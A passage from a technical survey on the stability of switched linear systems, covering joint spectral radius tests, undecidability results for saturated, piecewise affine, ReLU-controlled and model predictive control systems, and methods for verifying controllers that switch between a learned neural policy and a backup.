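This also gives a simple test for strict stability when the entries are rational. If ρ(A) ≥ 1, the pair is not strictly stable. If ρ(A) < 1, the numbers vᵀAˡu tend to zero at a computable rate, so we only need to check that finitely many of them have absolute value below 1. Both modes in the running pair have rank one. A round with ℓ ≥ 1 uses of A₁ gives 2s^(ℓ+1), so its rate is s · 2^(1/(ℓ+1)). This is largest at ℓ = 1, where it again equals s√2.

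The best pattern can still be very long. Dai and colleagues consider the pair

A = (1 ε; 0 1) and B = (1 −1; 1 −1),

for which vᵀAˡu = ℓε. At ε = 0.01 no pattern of up to 100 steps grows exponentially. The best one uses A 273 times and B once, and ρ is about 1.0037.

The result covers only pairs of matrices. The restart matrix in the undecidability proof also has rank one, and with two more modes, the question "ρ ≤ 1" is already undecidable. Few controllers produce a rank-one mode, because it must erase everything about the state except one number in a single step. If F is invertible, as it is for a sampled physical machine with linear dynamics and no delay, each actuator can lower the rank of the closed loop by at most one, so a rank-one mode with n state variables needs at least n − 1 actuators.

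### A fixed number of switches

Restricting the switching signal is often more realistic than restricting the matrices. For example, a monitor that hands control to the backup and never takes it back makes only one switch. If at most k switches can occur, a run has at most k + 1 stretches, each with a single mode. If every mode is stable on its own, there are constants C ≥ 1 and r < 1 such that the matrix product over a stretch of length t has norm at most Crᵗ. The product over a whole run of length t therefore has norm at most C^(k+1)rᵗ, and the state shrinks to zero. If some mode is unstable, a run that uses only that mode fails to converge to zero from some starting state. So we can decide convergence by checking each mode separately.

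The pair of matrices in the running example, at s = 0.8, converges for every k, but the constant matters because twenty alternating steps, which take only nineteen switches, lengthened a state by a factor of 11.8.

Paul Bell, Vesa Halava and Mika Hirvensalo showed in 2010 that with a fixed number of switches convergence is decidable but boundedness is not. If the number of switches is fixed but the modes can come in any order, a common bound exists exactly when the powers of each mode's matrix are bounded, which is easy to decide. The problem becomes hard when we fix the bound in advance and ask whether some measurement of the state ever exceeds it.

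To see why, take a polynomial p with integer coefficients in the variables t₁, …, tₖ. Let the state list all monomials in these variables up to the degree of p², each multiplied by r^(t₁+…+tₖ) for some rational r between 0 and 1, along with one coordinate that is always 1. Mode i increases tᵢ by 1. This is a linear operation on the list, because (tᵢ + 1)² = tᵢ² + 2tᵢ + 1, and similarly for other powers. All variables start at zero. The measurement

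1 + r^(t₁+…+tₖ) · (½ − p²)

is linear in the state, and it exceeds 1 exactly when p = 0. Running each mode in turn for the right number of steps reaches any solution with k − 1 switches. An algorithm for this question would therefore decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in nonnegative integers. That is a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which Yuri Matiyasevich proved undecidable in 1970.

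The modes in this construction commute, so their growth rate is trivial to compute. Convergence depends only on behavior after very long stretches, whereas whether the measurement crosses a given threshold depends on the exact length of each stretch.

### Signals that follow an automaton

Many switching rules allow any number of switches but forbid certain sequences. *Stability of discrete-time switching systems with constrained switching sequences* (Philippe, Essick and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a controller that can fail, but never more than twice in a row. We can describe such a rule by an automaton, which is a graph whose arrows are labelled with modes. The rule allows only the signals that label some path in the graph. Three nodes are enough for the controller example, one each for zero, one and two failures since the controller last worked.

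The constrained joint spectral radius, which Xiongping Dai introduced in 2012, is defined like ρ except that the maximum covers only products along paths of the automaton. Every allowed trajectory shrinks to zero exactly when this radius is below 1. Philippe and Jungers (2014), in *Converse Lyapunov theorems for discrete-time linear switching systems with regular switching sequences*, note that forbidding more sequences cannot increase the radius.

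When switching is constrained, a single norm may not be enough to certify stability. If a one-dimensional state is alternately doubled and divided by 8, it halves per step on average, but doubling increases every norm. Philippe and colleagues therefore use one norm for each node. In this example, using 4|x| before a doubling and |x| before a division gives a value that halves at every step. A family of norms that shrinks along every arrow exists exactly when the constrained system is stable. If all the norms are quadratic, the best bound on the growth rate is at most √n times the true rate.

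Another approach turns the constrained rate into an ordinary joint spectral radius. Xu and Acikmese (2018), in *Approximation of The Constrained Joint Spectral Radius via Algebraic Lifting*, take an automaton in which each node has at most one outgoing arrow per mode. Let Fᵢ be the matrix with a 1 in row w and column v if the arrow for mode i leads from v to w, and 0 elsewhere. The lifted modes are

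Φᵢ = Fᵢ ⊗ Aᵢ.

The lifted state has a block of n coordinates for each node. The current node's block contains x, and the others are zero. If the automaton allows mode i at the current node, Φᵢ applies Aᵢ to x and moves the result to the next node's block. Otherwise, Φᵢ sends the lifted state to zero.

A product of lifted modes is the Kronecker product of the corresponding products of the Fᵢ and the Aᵢ. If no path is labelled by the signal, the first factor is zero. Otherwise the first factor is a nonzero 0–1 matrix with at most one 1 in each column, so in a suitable norm the lifted product has the same norm as the product of the Aᵢ. At every length, the largest norm of a lifted product therefore equals the largest norm of an allowed product of the Aᵢ, and ρ of the lifted modes equals the constrained rate.

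Xu and Acikmese tested this on four 2 × 2 modes that model controller failures, with a four-node automaton that prevents the same controller from failing twice in a row. Under free switching ρ is at least 1.134, so the system is unstable. Using the lifted 8 × 8 modes, they computed a constrained rate of 0.9748, accurate to six digits, in 13.7 seconds. Two earlier methods took about 10 and 19 minutes and gave much wider intervals.

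Unrestricted switching is the special case of an automaton with one node and a loop for each mode. Every Fᵢ is then the number 1, so lifting leaves the matrices unchanged. All the hardness results for unrestricted switching therefore apply to the constrained problem in general. Philippe, Millerioux and Jungers (2015), in *Deciding the boundedness and dead-beat stability of constrained switching systems*, point out that it is undecidable whether the constrained rate equals 1, but they give a polynomial-time test for whether it is 0.

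When an automaton restricts the switching, irreducible modes no longer guarantee bounded products when the rate is 1. For example, the shear (1 1; 0 1) and the matrix that exchanges the two coordinates share no invariant line, so together they are irreducible. If the automaton allows exchanges only in pairs, the exchanges cancel and leave powers of the shear, which grow without limit.

### Making each mode last

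A dwell time is a minimum number of steps for which a mode must act before the next switch. Under free switching, the running pair at s = 0.8 grows by a factor of 1.131 per step. Now require each mode to last at least two steps. The state still doubles only when A₁ acts immediately after A₂, but this can now happen at most once every four steps. The pattern A₂, A₂, A₁, A₁ achieves it, so the constrained rate is

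0.8 · 2^(1/4) ≈ 0.951,

and the system is stable. The automaton needs four nodes:

| Node | What has just acted | A₁ leads to | A₂ leads to | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | A₁, for one step | b | forbidden | 1 |
| b | A₁, for two or more steps | b | c | 1.2 |
| c | A₂, for one step | forbidden | d | 1.44 |
| d | A₂, for two or more steps | a | d | 1.7 |

The weights give a certificate that is easy to check by hand. After the first step the second coordinate is either zero or equal to the first, so we can measure the state by |x₁| times the weight of the current node. The arrow from d to a doubles x₁ and then multiplies it by 0.8, which changes the measure by a factor of 1.6/1.7, or about 0.94. The other arrows multiply x₁ by 0.8 and change the measure by a factor of at most 0.96. The measure therefore falls by at least 4 per cent at every step.

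With a dwell time of D steps the rate is s · 2^(1/(2D)), so a long enough dwell time stabilises the pair whenever s is below 1. At s = 0.99 this takes 35 steps. A long enough dwell time also stabilises any finite set of stable modes, because a high enough power of each mode's matrix has norm below 1. İlhan and Karabacak (2014), in *Graph-Based Dwell Time Computation Methods for Discrete-Time Switched Linear Systems*, calculate a sufficient dwell time from a weighted graph of the permitted switches.

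If there is also a maximum dwell time, *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Discrete-Time Switched Linear Systems* (2021) gives an exact criterion based on blocks of L consecutive stretches between switches. The number of blocks grows quickly with L. For example, two modes that can each last two to five steps have about 2.1 million blocks of ten stretches. For continuous time, *Stability under dwell time constraints* (2024) reduces the problem to computing a joint spectral radius on a graph. This is practical up to about dimension ten, or several hundred for systems that keep all coordinates nonnegative.

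A dwell time is the easiest of these assumptions to impose on a composite controller, since it only takes a timer in the monitor. But requiring the task policy to run for at least two steps could delay the backup in an emergency. For the running pair, we can avoid this delay by requiring the backup A₂ to run for at least three steps and letting the task policy A₁ stop at any time. A full cycle still takes at least four steps, and the rate is again 0.951. The backup can then take over immediately, even when the neural network misses a deadline, and only the return to the task policy has to wait. The guarantee holds regardless of which states trigger a switch.

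## Hardness when the state decides the switching

A real monitor reads the state, so once the designer fixes its rule, each initial state produces exactly one switching signal, and most signals never occur. A joint spectral radius above 1 therefore does not prove that a given monitor fails.

At s = 0.8, the running pair has ρ of about 1.131, but every trajectory converges to zero if a monitor applies A₁ when |x₁| ≥ |x₂| and A₂ otherwise. This is because the second coordinate is zero after at most two steps from any initial state, and only A₁ acts from then on.

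Suppose the monitor now applies A₂ when |x₁| > |x₂| and A₁ otherwise. From (1, 0), this produces the same alternation through (0.8, 0.8), which multiplies the state by 1.28 every two steps. The outcome depends on how the monitor treats ties. If it chose A₂ at (0.8, 0.8), it would apply A₂ forever and every trajectory would shrink. If measurement noise settled each tie independently, with equal probability for each matrix, the long-run growth factor would be 0.8 · 2^(1/3), or about 1.008 per step, and the state would almost surely still diverge.

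*Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) has an example in continuous time, with the modes

B₁ = (−0.2 −2; 1 −0.2) and B₂ = (−0.2 −1; 2 −0.2).

Each mode alone makes the state spiral into the origin, but badly timed switching makes it diverge. The rule in the example switches from B₁ to B₂ only when each coordinate of the state is within 0.2 of (0, −2), and back only when each is within 0.2 of (2, 0). A trained network supplies a Lyapunov function for each mode, and these functions certify the rule for states between 0.5 and 6 from the origin.

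Under B₁ the quantity x₁² + 2x₂² never increases, and under B₂ the same holds for 2x₁² + x₂². The quantity 2x₁² + x₂² is at most 4.92 just after a switch to B₂, so |x₁| stays below 1.57 and the state cannot get close enough to (2, 0) to switch back. The same argument, with the coordinates exchanged, applies after a switch to B₁. Every trajectory therefore switches at most once, and the system is stable.

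### Storing a switching signal in one number

Knowing the rule settled these examples, but it does not help in general. Blondel and Tsitsiklis studied about the simplest monitor possible, which compares one measurement, cᵀx, with zero, where c is a fixed vector. It applies a matrix A₊ when cᵀx ≥ 0 and A₋ when cᵀx < 0. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every rational A₊, A₋ and c, whether all trajectories stay bounded.

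The proof starts from two arbitrary matrices, here also called A₊ and A₋, that act on a state z. It adds two coordinates, v and y, and lets the sign of y choose the mode:

| | If y ≥ 0 | If y < 0 |
|---|---|---|
| v becomes | v/4 | v/4 |
| y becomes | y/2 − v/4 | y/2 + v/4 |
| z becomes | A₊z | A₋z |

Suppose v is positive and let r = y/v. Each step replaces r by 2r − 1 if r ≥ 0 and by 2r + 1 if r < 0. If r is written as a sum ±1/2 ± 1/4 ± 1/8 ± …, the leading sign determines the mode, and the step then deletes the leading term and doubles the rest, which brings the next sign to the front. The initial value of r therefore encodes the whole switching signal in binary.

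For example, −1/3 equals −1/2 + 1/4 − 1/8 + …. Suppose the system starts from v = 1, y = −1/3 and z = (1, 0), with A₁ as A₊, A₂ as A₋ and again s = 0.8. Then r alternates between −1/3 and 1/3, and the modes alternate too. Every two steps, z grows by a factor of 1.28, while v and y shrink to zero.

The system can produce any sequence of signs except one that ends with a minus followed by pluses for ever, although Blondel and Tsitsiklis call the sequence completely arbitrary. The exception arises because −1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … is zero, and zero counts as positive. The proof doesn't need these sequences, because for the matrices built from probabilistic automata, some repeated pattern diverges whenever the products are unbounded, and r can store any repeated pattern. All trajectories are therefore bounded exactly when all products of A₊ and A₋ are bounded, and whether the products are bounded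 is undecidable. The construction adds two dimensions to the 35 × 35 pairs described earlier, so 37 state variables are enough for undecidability.

This result concerns boundedness. In the same construction, every trajectory converges to zero exactly when the joint spectral radius of A₊ and A₋ is below 1, so deciding convergence there is the same open problem as deciding strict stability. Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved in 1999 that deciding convergence for these two-region systems is NP-hard.

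The construction also relies on exact real numbers. Any error in r doubles at every step, so if we start from −0.333 instead of −1/3, the modes alternate as planned for only ten steps. A physical sensor could not preserve a long signal.

### Piecewise affine and saturated systems

The next results concern global asymptotic stability. A system has this property if every trajectory converges to the equilibrium and the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable, meaning that for any given distance, trajectories that start close enough to the equilibrium stay within that distance of it.

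A piecewise affine system divides the state space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries and applies a map x → Ax + b in each. Linear controllers form such a system when a monitor switches between them by checking linear inequalities. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001), in *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems*, proved that global asymptotic stability is undecidable for these systems, even in the plane, if the map may be discontinuous at the boundaries. It is also undecidable whether all trajectories converge to the origin and whether they all reach it exactly.

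Their proof simulates a two-counter machine like the one in Condon and Lipton's proof. Any number x with 1 − 2^(−w) ≤ x < 1 − 2^(−w−1) represents a counter with the value w. Adding 1 to the counter halves the distance from x to 1, subtracting 1 doubles it, and the counter is zero exactly when x is below ½. The coordinate x₂ stores one counter. The fractional part of x₁ stores the other, and the integer part of x₁ stores the machine's position in its program. When the machine halts, the state jumps to the origin.

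Every configuration of the machine now corresponds to a box of states, so the simulation doesn't depend on one exact starting point. But the system is stable only if the machine halts from every configuration, including those that no normal run would reach. Blondel and colleagues therefore limit the number of steps the machine can take. When it reaches the limit, it returns to one chosen starting configuration and runs again with a higher limit. If the original program halts from there, the limit eventually becomes high enough for it to finish, whatever the machine was doing at first. Otherwise, the machine restarts forever. An algorithm that decides stability would therefore also decide the halting problem.

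Jumps are natural when a monitor switches between controllers, but stability can be hard to decide even without them. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001), in *The Stability of Saturated Linear Dynamical Systems Is Undecidable*, proved that global asymptotic stability is undecidable for continuous piecewise affine systems in three dimensions. It is decidable for continuous maps in one dimension, where the system is stable exactly when f(x) and f(f(x)) are both below x for every positive x and both above x for every negative x. The continuous two-dimensional case and the discontinuous one-dimensional case were still open in 2001.

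Their main theorem concerns a much narrower class, the saturated linear systems

x(t+1) = sat(A x(t)),

where sat replaces every coordinate above 1 by 1 and every coordinate below −1 by −1. Such limits are common, since actuators can push only so hard. Close to the origin nothing saturates, so the eigenvalues of A decide stability there. Far from the origin they can be useless. Compare

A = (2 −2; 2 −2) and A = (2 −1; 4 −2).

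Both matrices square to zero, so without saturation every state reaches the origin in two steps. With saturation this is still true of the left matrix, because the first step makes the two coordinates equal and the second cancels them. The right matrix sends (1, 1) to (1, 2), which saturation turns back into (1, 1), so a system that starts at (1, 1) stays there.

The joint spectral radius gives a sufficient test for stability. Saturation multiplies each coordinate of Ax by a factor between 0 and 1, so sat(Ax) is a weighted average of the vectors we get by setting some coordinates of Ax to zero. The saturated system is therefore globally stable if the 2ⁿ matrices we get by setting rows of A to zero have a joint spectral radius below 1. But a stable system can fail this test. For example, the system with A = (2 −2; 2 −2) is stable, but setting the second row of A to zero gives a matrix with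 spectral radius 2.

No algorithm gives the right answer for every rational A when the dimension is part of the input. Blondel and colleagues prove this by simulating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A saturated linear system has no constant terms, so they use one coordinate in place of the number 1. This coordinate is a flag that stays at 1 only while the rest of the state represents a running computation. Once the flag falls below 1, its distance from 1 at least doubles every round until the flag is exactly zero, and then all the other coordinates become zero too. A state can therefore avoid reaching the origin only if it represents a computation that never halts. P. K. Hooper proved in 1966 that no algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine has a configuration from which it never halts.

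The question stays undecidable even if some power of A is zero, as in the two examples. The question is easy if A is symmetric, because the Euclidean norm of A then equals its spectral radius and saturation never lengthens a vector.

A program can confirm stability whenever the system is stable. After one step, all states are in the cube whose coordinates lie between −1 and 1. If the eigenvalues of A are inside the unit circle, the program computes the image of the whole cube after one step, two steps and so on, and stops once the image is strictly inside the cube. No coordinate saturates after that, so the system behaves linearly and converges. The program eventually stops for every stable system, but no computable function of the dimension bounds how long it takes.

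No search can confirm every unstable case, because running it alongside the search that confirms stable cases would decide the question. A program can list every saturated system with a nonzero state that returns to itself, so some unstable saturated systems must have no periodic trajectory except the origin. Similarly, the two scaled shears at α* were not strictly stable, even though every periodic switching signal drove the state to zero.

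### Neural networks and predictive controllers

A controller can cause the same difficulty without any monitor. Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each pattern of active and inactive units gives a different affine map, so a controller that is a ReLU network switches between affine maps depending on the state.

Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, considers linear plants x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bψ(x(t)), where ψ is a ReLU network and all matrices, weights and biases are rational. Global asymptotic stability is undecidable for this class. The reduction takes one line, because two units can reproduce saturation exactly:

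sat(a) = ReLU(a + 1) − ReLU(a − 1) − 1.

Given a saturated system x(t+1) = sat(Dx(t)), we set A = 0 and B = I and let the network compute sat(Dx). One hidden layer with two units per state variable is enough, which means four units for D = (2 −1; 4 −2). At the state (1, 1), these units output 2, 3, 0 and 1, and the network outputs (1, 1), so the state stays at (1, 1).

The argument extends from A = 0 to plants with dynamics of their own. For any A and any invertible B, the network can cancel Ax and replace it with sat(Dx), since two units per output can also reproduce any linear function. The argument requires as many actuators as state variables.

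The theorem also implies that no algorithm can compute, from the plant and the weights, a size at which a sum-of-squares certificate is guaranteed to exist whenever the loop is stable.

Model predictive control chooses commands by optimisation instead of training. At every step, the controller predicts the next N states, finds the sequence of commands that minimises a cost function subject to the constraints, and applies only the first command. For a linear system with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, engineers have long known that the resulting closed loop is continuous and piecewise affine. To prove that its stability is undecidable, one still has to show that predictive controllers can reproduce systems already known to be hard, because a problem that is hard in general can be easy on a special class.

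Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, does this with a horizon of a single step. Given a matrix A, take the plant x(t+1) = 2Ax(t) + u(t). The controller minimises

‖u‖² + ‖z‖², where z = 2Ax + u is the next state,

subject to every coordinate of z lying between −1 and 1. Substituting u = z − 2Ax turns the cost into

‖z − 2Ax‖² + ‖z‖² = 2‖z − Ax‖² + 2‖Ax‖².

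The last term doesn't depend on z, so the best next state is the point of the cube closest to Ax. That point is sat(Ax), so the closed loop is the saturated system.

When A = (2 −1; 4 −2), a controller that looks only one step ahead can leave the plant stuck away from the origin. At (1, 1), the command (−2, −4) would bring the plant to the origin at a cost of 20, while the command (−1, −3) would leave it at (1, 1) at a cost of 12. The controller chooses the second command because its cost is lower, then incurs the same cost of 12 at every later step.

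The optimisation in this construction always has exactly one solution, so the hardness does not come from missing or ambiguous commands. Löfberg gives similar constructions in which the only constraints are limits on the commands, and in which the controller may exceed those limits with a penalty.

Another construction fixes the size of the plant at three state variables and six commands. Take a continuous piecewise affine map φ in three dimensions with φ(0) = 0, and write each coordinate as a difference p − q, where p and q are maxima of finitely many affine functions. The plant is x(t+1) = v − w, with three commands in v and three in w, and the constraints are v ≥ p(x) and w ≥ q(x). Adding the same function to p and q leaves their difference unchanged, so we can make both at least as large as |φ|. Raising any command above its lower limit then only increases the cost, so the controller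 sets v = p(x) and w = q(x), and the next state is φ(x). Only the number of inequalities and their coefficients vary from case to case.

The same decomposition works for neural networks, because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). A large enough ReLU network can therefore compute φ, and stability under such networks is undecidable even with three state variables.

The theorem rules out only a test that gives the right answer for every controller. Engineers can still design predictive controllers that are stable by construction, for example by adding suitable constraints and costs at the end of the horizon.

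### Near the equilibrium and far from it

In the reductions for piecewise affine systems, saturated systems, networks and predictive controllers, the system's behaviour is easy to determine near the origin but hard to determine far from it. An engineer who only needs stability in a small neighbourhood of the origin could therefore hope to avoid this hardness.

For a differential equation dx/dt = F(x), where F consists of polynomials with rational coefficients, eigenvalues give no information about stability if the linear part of F is zero. In 1976 Vladimir Arnold asked whether an algorithm can decide stability for polynomials of a fixed degree. He later conjectured that none exists when the dimension and degree are high enough.

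*Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Korda, 2026) proved the conjecture in September for homogeneous polynomials, whose terms all have the same degree. The problem is undecidable even in five dimensions, for a suitable odd degree. Korda obtained the proof with ChatGPT 6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and the main theorem has a formal proof in Lean.

In a homogeneous system, scaling the initial state scales the whole trajectory and otherwise changes only its speed, so trajectories behave the same way near the origin and far from it. The origin is therefore Lyapunov stable exactly when there is a constant C such that, along every trajectory, the norm of the state never exceeds C times its initial value. This condition is the continuous-time counterpart of bounded matrix products.

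The main proof again uses restarts with growing budgets. The direction of the state simulates a machine, and the length of the state grows with the number of restarts. If the program halts after T steps, at most about T restarts can occur from any initial direction, which gives the constant C. If the program never halts, some trajectory grows without limit.

Asymptotic stability adds to Lyapunov stability the requirement that trajectories converge to the origin. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Shevchenko, Liu and Liu, October 2026) proves that this stronger property is undecidable for every odd degree from three upwards, in every sufficiently large dimension. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra generated the original results, which also have a Lean proof. The other degrees are easy. For degree one, the eigenvalues determine stability. For an even degree,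 the system is never asymptotically stable, because reflecting a trajectory that approaches the origin through the origin and reversing time gives a trajectory that leaves it.

Shevchenko and colleagues reduce the degree to three with a lifting like the one that approximates the joint spectral radius. For a system of degree 2k + 1, the new state lists all products of k coordinates. The rate of change of such a product has degree 3k in the old coordinates, so it is cubic in the new ones. An extra term pushes the lifted state back whenever it stops being a consistent list of products. The lifted system has a very large dimension, which they do not compute.

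They also prove that, without homogeneity, asymptotic stability in a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium is undecidable for every degree of three or more, again in sufficiently large dimensions.

| System | Undecidable property | State variables that suffice | Hard even near the equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two linear modes, chosen by the sign of one coordinate | boundedness | 37 | yes |
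| Piecewise affine, with jumps | global asymptotic stability | 2 | not shown by this proof |
| Piecewise affine, continuous | global asymptotic stability | 3 | not shown by this proof |
| Saturated linear | global asymptotic stability | no fixed number known in 2001 | no, eigenvalues decide |
| Linear plant with a ReLU network | global asymptotic stability | 3, if the network may be large | not shown by this proof |
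| Linear predictive control | global asymptotic stability | 3, with 6 commands | not shown by this proof |
| Homogeneous polynomial, a suitable odd degree | Lyapunov stability | 5 | yes |
| Homogeneous polynomial, any odd degree from 3 | global asymptotic stability | a large number, not computed | yes |

A theorem by Ahmadi and Bachir El Khadir guarantees an algebraic certificate for every stable case in the last row, so a search can confirm each one. No similar theorem is known for Lyapunov stability.

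Some low-dimensional cases remain open. For homogeneous polynomial systems, both kinds of stability are decidable in two dimensions, but Korda leaves Lyapunov stability unresolved in three and four. Löfberg does not know whether stability under predictive control is still undecidable when the plant has only a few state variables and a single input.

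## Verifying a composite controller that contains a learned policy

The hardness results suggest a short argument against composite controllers:

1. A controller that switches between a learned policy and a backup is a switched system.
2. Stability of switched systems is undecidable or NP-hard.
3. So nobody can verify such a controller.

The first premise holds for linear plants, and approximately for other plants near a shared equilibrium. The second also holds, although the details depend on the question. Under arbitrary switching, boundedness is undecidable, while strict stability is NP-hard to decide and not known to be decidable. For plants controlled by a ReLU network, global asymptotic stability is undecidable. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) points out that deciding stability is NP-hard even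 with a single neuron. One ReLU gives only two modes, so the size of the network can't be the only source of the difficulty.

The hardness results concern algorithms that must answer correctly for every system in a family, so they don't rule out proving that an engineer's one system is stable. If its modes are rational matrices with ρ < 1, an exhaustive search will eventually find a proof of stability, though it may take far too long.

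The engineer also doesn't need an answer in every case. A verifier can accept the systems it proves stable within an hour and reject all others, including some that are stable. Such a verifier never accepts an unstable system, and no hardness theorem rules it out. Its usefulness depends on how many stable systems it rejects.

Engineers can also design the controller so that stability is easy to prove. Suppose the backup reduces some norm of the state to at most r times its current value at every step, with r below 1. Before passing on a command from the policy, the monitor predicts the next state and checks that its norm is also at most r times the current value. If it isn't, the backup acts instead. The composite controller is then stable whatever the policy does, so nobody has to analyse the network. For the running pair at s = 0.8, with A₂ as the backup, the largest absolute coordinate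 is a suitable norm, since A₂ reduces it to at most 0.8 times its value. The monitor lets A₁ act at (1, 0) but not at (0.8, 0.8), where A₁ would lead to (1.28, 0). Every trajectory shrinks by at least 20 per cent per step in this norm, even though the pair's joint spectral radius is 1.131.

Another option is to let the network add only a small correction to the backup's command. If the correction is at most L times the size of the state, and a command of size 1 changes the state by at most g, each step multiplies the state's norm by at most r + gL. With r = 0.9 and g = 1, any L below 0.1 guarantees stability, for a network of any size.

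Both designs reduce performance, which is the strongest point in favour of the original argument. The monitor prevents a robot from briefly moving away from its path to get around an obstacle, and a correction of less than 10 per cent may not be worth learning. Rejecting a policy outright reduces performance further, because only the backup is left. An engineer who wants to keep an unrestricted policy has to analyse the network, which can be impractical even with methods that are allowed to stop without an answer. Many of these methods divide the state space into boxes. With 100 intervals per coordinate, there are 10⁴ boxes in the plane but 10²⁴ for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. Verifying a large, unrestricted composite controller may therefore be impractical, even though the hardness results don't show that a given one is unverifiable.

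### One matrix for each activation pattern

For a linear plant with a ReLU policy, the joint spectral radius gives a direct test. Let the plant be x(t+1) = Fx(t) + Gu(t), and let π be a policy that no longer changes, with π(0) = 0. As we saw, for each activation pattern, meaning each combination of active and inactive ReLUs, the policy is an affine function, π(x) = Kx + c. For a network with one hidden layer, input weights W₁ and output weights W₂, the gain matrix is

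K = W₂ D W₁,

where D is diagonal, with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one.

The constant c seems to spoil the connection with matrix products, but we can get rid of it by following the policy along the straight segment from the equilibrium to x. The segment passes through finitely many patterns. If pattern i holds on a fraction wᵢ of the segment, the policy's output changes by wᵢKᵢx on that part. The output starts at zero and never jumps, so the changes add up to

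π(x) = (w₁K₁ + w₂K₂ + …) x.

The fractions add up to 1, so at x the policy acts like a weighted average of its gain matrices. The next state is therefore x multiplied by a weighted average of the matrices Mᵢ = F + GKᵢ.

As we saw, averaging matrices doesn't raise the joint spectral radius. So if ρ is below 1 for the set of all Mᵢ together with the backup mode, every trajectory converges to zero exponentially, no matter which monitor chooses between the two controllers. The test for saturated systems in the previous section is a special case in which each pattern sets some rows of a matrix to zero.

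For an example, take A₂ from the running pair as the backup, and suppose that under the policy the closed loop is

(x₁, x₂) → (s(x₁ + h(x₂)), 0),

where h(0) = 0 and h has slope 1 when |x₂| is between 1 and 2 and slope ½ everywhere else. The policy's pattern matrices are A₁ and s(1 ½; 0 0). At x₂ = 2, half of the segment has each slope, so h(2) = 1.5 and the policy acts like a matrix with ¾ in place of the ½. Neither pattern matrix has a Euclidean norm above s√2, and A₁ and A₂ alone already give ρ = s√2. At s = 0.7 this is about 0.990, so the composite controller is stable with any monitor.

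### Counting and pruning the patterns

A single hidden layer of 20 units has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 conceivable on/off patterns, but most never occur. With two state variables, each unit switches on or off along a line, and 20 lines divide the plane into at most 211 pieces. With n state variables, the maximum is the sum of the binomial coefficients (20 choose k) for k from 0 to n, which is 6,196 when n = 4. For 100 units, the maximum is 5,051 with two state variables and about 4.1 million with four.

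A linear program can quickly determine whether any state produces a given pattern. Leaving out the impossible patterns saves time and can determine whether the test succeeds. Six ReLUs are enough to compute h, and only six of their 64 conceivable patterns occur. In one impossible pattern, the slopes of four units add up to 2. Including its matrix, s(1 2; 0 0), would raise ρ to at least s√3, or 1.21 at s = 0.7, and the test would fail even though no state produces that pattern.

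We can also drop every matrix that repeats another or is an average of others. For the rest, the simplest certificate is a common quadratic function, which needs one matrix inequality per pattern. With n state variables, its bound on ρ is at most √n times too high, however many matrices there are, so with four state variables it is at most twice too high.

Even with an exact value of ρ, the test rejects some stable systems. In the example, it fails at s = 0.72 because s√2 is about 1.018. But the average slope of h between 0 and x₂ is never more than ¾, so the true growth rate is at most 0.72 · √1.75, or about 0.953, under any monitor. The test allows for a state at which the policy acts like A₁ alone, but no such state exists. The test is also stricter than stability requires. The averaging argument works for the segment between any two states, so whenever the test succeeds, any two trajectories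 with the same switching signal approach each other, which need not happen in a stable system.

Saturation causes a more basic problem. Where the actuators are at their limits, the policy's output is constant, its gain is zero, and the pattern matrix is F itself. If the plant is unstable without control, the test must fail, as it should. One plant that Detailleur and colleagues study has a coordinate that follows x₂ → 1.05x₂ + 0.1u, with u between −1 and 1. From x₂ = 2, even u = −1 only holds the coordinate at 2.

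A local version of the test still works for such plants. The first step is to list the patterns that occur in some box around the equilibrium. The next is to find a norm that the backup and all the patterns' matrices shrink, and to take the largest ball of that norm that fits inside the box. A ball contains the whole segment from its centre to any of its points, so the averages involve only patterns from the list. Every trajectory that starts in the ball stays in it and converges.

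### What the test takes for granted

The averaging argument works only if the policy and the backup share exactly the same equilibrium, and training rarely makes π(0) exactly zero. If π(0) = c and every matrix shrinks the norm to at most r times its value, we can conclude only that the state ends up within about ‖Gc‖/(1 − r) of the equilibrium. At r = 0.99, this bound is 100 times ‖Gc‖, the effect of the offset in a single step. One simple remedy is to subtract the network's output at the origin from its output everywhere, as Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) do in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*. Another is to adjust the last layer after training, as Detailleur and colleagues do. Neither remedy helps if the backup is meant to stop the machine somewhere other than the policy's equilibrium.

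The plant's matrices must also be accurate, because the norm is guaranteed to certify stability only if the errors in them are smaller than its margin. The next section covers dynamics known only from samples.

Finally, a vehicle with a stable controller can still leave its lane, because the state may cross a boundary while converging to zero. The certifying norm can help here too, because a trajectory that starts in one of its balls stays in that ball. If the ball contains only permitted states, the vehicle never crosses the boundary. But the norm gives no guarantee for a trajectory that starts outside the largest such ball, even if the starting state is permitted.

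### Training a certificate along with the policy

The pattern test assumes a linear plant. For nonlinear plants, a common approach is to train a second network V as a Lyapunov function, while the policy learns to make V decrease. A separate program then checks whether V decreases everywhere in a region. If it finds a state where V does not decrease, that state goes into the training data and training continues.

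In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) verified learned controllers for two plants with two state variables each, an inverted pendulum and a vehicle that follows a circle. Each policy is a ReLU network with 177 parameters that first learns to imitate a linear controller. Their preferred control Lyapunov function V is half the squared length of a vector computed by another network. That network's design guarantees that V is positive away from the equilibrium, so they only need to check that V decreases.

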